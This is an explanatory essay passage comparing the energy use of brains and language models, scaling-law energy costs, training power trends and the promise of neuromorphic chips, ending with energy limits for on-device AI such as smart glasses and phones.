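*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired engineering, compares the energy that brains and language models use per word. A brain runs on about 20 watts and people talk at about 200 words a minute, so a brain uses about 6 joules a word. In public benchmarks of 12 language models on Nvidia chips, the models used less energy per word. Critics often point out that a single AI chip draws hundreds of watts, but comparing power alone doesn't account for how much work the brain and the chip each do.

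Speech is an odd measure of office work, though. A person might take two hours to write a report that an agent produces with 10 Wh, which is within Ritchie's range.

| What the comparison counts | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The brain, or the AI chips | 40 Wh | 6 Wh |
| The whole body, or the whole data centre | 200 Wh | 10 Wh |
| The same, plus a share of learning | 840 Wh | 41 Wh |

The human body uses about 100 watts, which comes to 22 megawatt-hours over 25 years of growing up and studying. Olin-Ammentorp equates this with the energy used to train a model with ten billion weights. Spread over a career of 68,000 working hours, a person's 22 megawatt-hours add about 320 Wh to each hour. For the model, the energy of Grok 4's training run is divided across ten billion tasks. At 22 megawatt-hours per person, that run used as much energy as 14,000 people do in their first 25 years.

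The model uses less energy in every row, but I would not rely on the last two. A person's body uses nearly the same energy whether or not they write the report, so giving the job to a model adds 10 Wh to total consumption and saves almost nothing. The comparison also assumes that the two reports are equally good. If someone spends half an hour checking the model's version, their body uses 50 Wh, five times what the model used to write it.

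The model's advantage also depends on crowds. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it can share that reading among all the users it serves at once. Olin-Ammentorp writes the energy per token as

E(b) ≈ m + k / b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, m is the energy that each request needs for itself, and k is the energy of moving the weights. An H100 can read its main memory at up to 3.3 terabytes a second, so it can go through a 10-gigabyte model about 330 times a second. One user gets at most 330 tokens a second out of that, while a batch of 64 gets about 21,000 for the same reading.

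A brain serves only one person. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that its synapses store between 59 and 590 terabytes, compared with 288 gigabytes for the processor with the most memory among 170 AI processors. The old claim that brains are more efficient may well still be true for a single user who needs an immediate response.

### Why each gain costs a multiple of the last

When a developer divides computation sensibly between weights and data, the scaling law given earlier reduces to

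L ≈ E + K / C^κ

C is the training computation and K is a constant. The exponent κ is αβ / (α + β), or about 0.15 with the Chinchilla paper's values. Each 10% cut in the error above the floor therefore takes about twice as much computation as the last. Three such cuts take about eight times the original computation and reduce the error above the floor by about 27%.

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, March 2026) works out what this means for electricity use. The C in the formula is an abstract amount of work. The energy used is C divided by efficiency, the work done per joule, which depends on the chips, numerical precision, architecture and software. If each step doubles the work, efficiency must also double at each step to keep energy use constant.

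Lu's worked example uses a smaller exponent, 0.063, so error falls more slowly. If a developer spends the same amount of energy on training every year for ten years, with no gain in efficiency, the error above the floor falls by about 14% under Lu's formula. If efficiency doubles every two years, as chip efficiency did under Moore's law, it falls by about 25%.

Companies have scaled up AI training partly by buying more power. Epoch AI finds that computation for the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year while their power demand grew 2.2-fold. Better chips explain only part of the difference. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts their efficiency gain at roughly 40% a year, and longer runs explain much of the rest. The record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months and, according to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity has doubled every seven, which also works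 out to about 40% more computing per watt each year.

Power use can't keep growing like that for long. Epoch AI expects the largest runs of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts, and Ostrovsky notes that the largest power plant in the United States generates about 7. Companies can delay the limit for a while by linking several sites. After that, Lu's claim should hold more or less literally.

Meanwhile, existing abilities keep getting cheaper. The *AI Index 2025*, cited by Lu, reports that the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. That is about 17-fold a year, far faster than chips improve, because developers also learned to get the same score from smaller models. Price is an imperfect guide to energy use, since competition can also lower prices.

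Frontier training runs, by contrast, have used more energy. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million, and Ostrovsky says that growth in model size has outweighed the savings from efficiency. Energy use per task will therefore fall every year for a firm satisfied with last year's abilities, but may rise for one that insists on the best model.

### Chips that compute only when something changes

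Neuromorphic hardware imitates the brain in two ways. Its artificial neurons send signals, called spikes, only when their accumulated input reaches a threshold, and it stores weights next to the circuits that use them, so the weights hardly move. A typical neuron in the brain receives about 4,200 inputs a second and fires about once every 1.4 seconds.

A conventional chip processes every pixel of every frame from a security camera, even when the corridor it watches is empty. If only 1% of the pixels change between frames, an event-driven chip could do as little as a hundredth of the arithmetic. The saving shrinks when more of the input changes. Nearly every pixel changes in video from a moving car, and every token in a text is new, although parts of the network may still stay inactive. Chips can also save energy by reducing the energy used to move weights, and this saving doesn't depend on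 the input. Moving weights uses the most energy per token when a chip isn't processing many requests together.

Fellous and colleagues ask whether such chips could replace digital simulations of large models on glasses and smartphones. They attribute some of today's power use to simulating networks digitally when a circuit could do the same work through its own physics. In *LIFE*, a proposal from Nokia Bell Labs, Lee and Hosangadi (2026) rate spiking networks as highly energy-efficient, especially on neuromorphic hardware. They also note that small spiking networks lose accuracy, and that the usual training procedure works badly because it needs smooth changes, while a spike either happens or doesn't.

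That rating is not a measurement, and the measurements people quote deserve some suspicion. Neuromorphic demonstrations tend to use toy tasks, such as recognising a hand gesture or one of a few spoken commands. These tasks suit the chip because the networks fit in its own memory and the input is mostly inactive. A demonstration can also exaggerate the chip's advantage by comparing it with a graphics processor that handles one request at a time and leaves most of its capacity unused. Large savings are believable under those conditions, but they don't carry over to a language model with billions of weights. A convincing test would run the same model at the same accuracy on both kinds of hardware, for one user and for many, and measure the energy used by the whole machine.

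The remaining energy savings from more efficient arithmetic may be smaller than enthusiasts suggest. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. Most of the 170 processors fell short of the lower figure, though some using low-precision numbers reached it, and the trend suggests that ordinary chips could close the gap within a decade. Olin-Ammentorp therefore advises neuromorphic engineers to leave arithmetic to the chip companies and work on dense memory and learning in place.

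### What energy limits

Energy is not a limit on intelligence as such. The brain supports a great deal of intelligence on 20 watts, and data centres can supply a model with millions of times more power. Energy does limit how far a developer can reduce prediction error with a given method, but the scaling law only describes how much energy each reduction takes, and it includes no point at which further reductions become impossible.

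Electricity is not yet the main part of that price either. At the 8 to 20 cents a kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes, Grok 4's 310 GWh would cost $25–62 million, or 5–13% of the $490 million total. For now, a company is more likely to run short of grid connections than of money for electricity.

Energy is a much harder constraint on where a model can run. Suppose a pair of glasses has a one-watt-hour battery that must last ten hours, which leaves a tenth of a watt for everything. A machine as efficient as a brain would drain the battery in three minutes, and four answers at Google's figure of 0.24 Wh each would use nearly all of it. The glasses can send questions to a data centre instead, but this requires a connection and adds a delay. A car in a tunnel or a robot in a collapsed building may not have a connection.

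A device also serves only one user, so it can't spread the energy used to move the weights across many users' requests. Developers therefore make the models small. At eight bits a weight, the models that Liquid AI sells for such uses take from about a third of a gigabyte to just over eight, and the smaller ones fit easily on a phone. Large models help indirectly, since developers use them to train the small ones, as Google did with its Flash models. Phones can thus do more offline as frontier models grow, even though the frontier models themselves will never fit on them.
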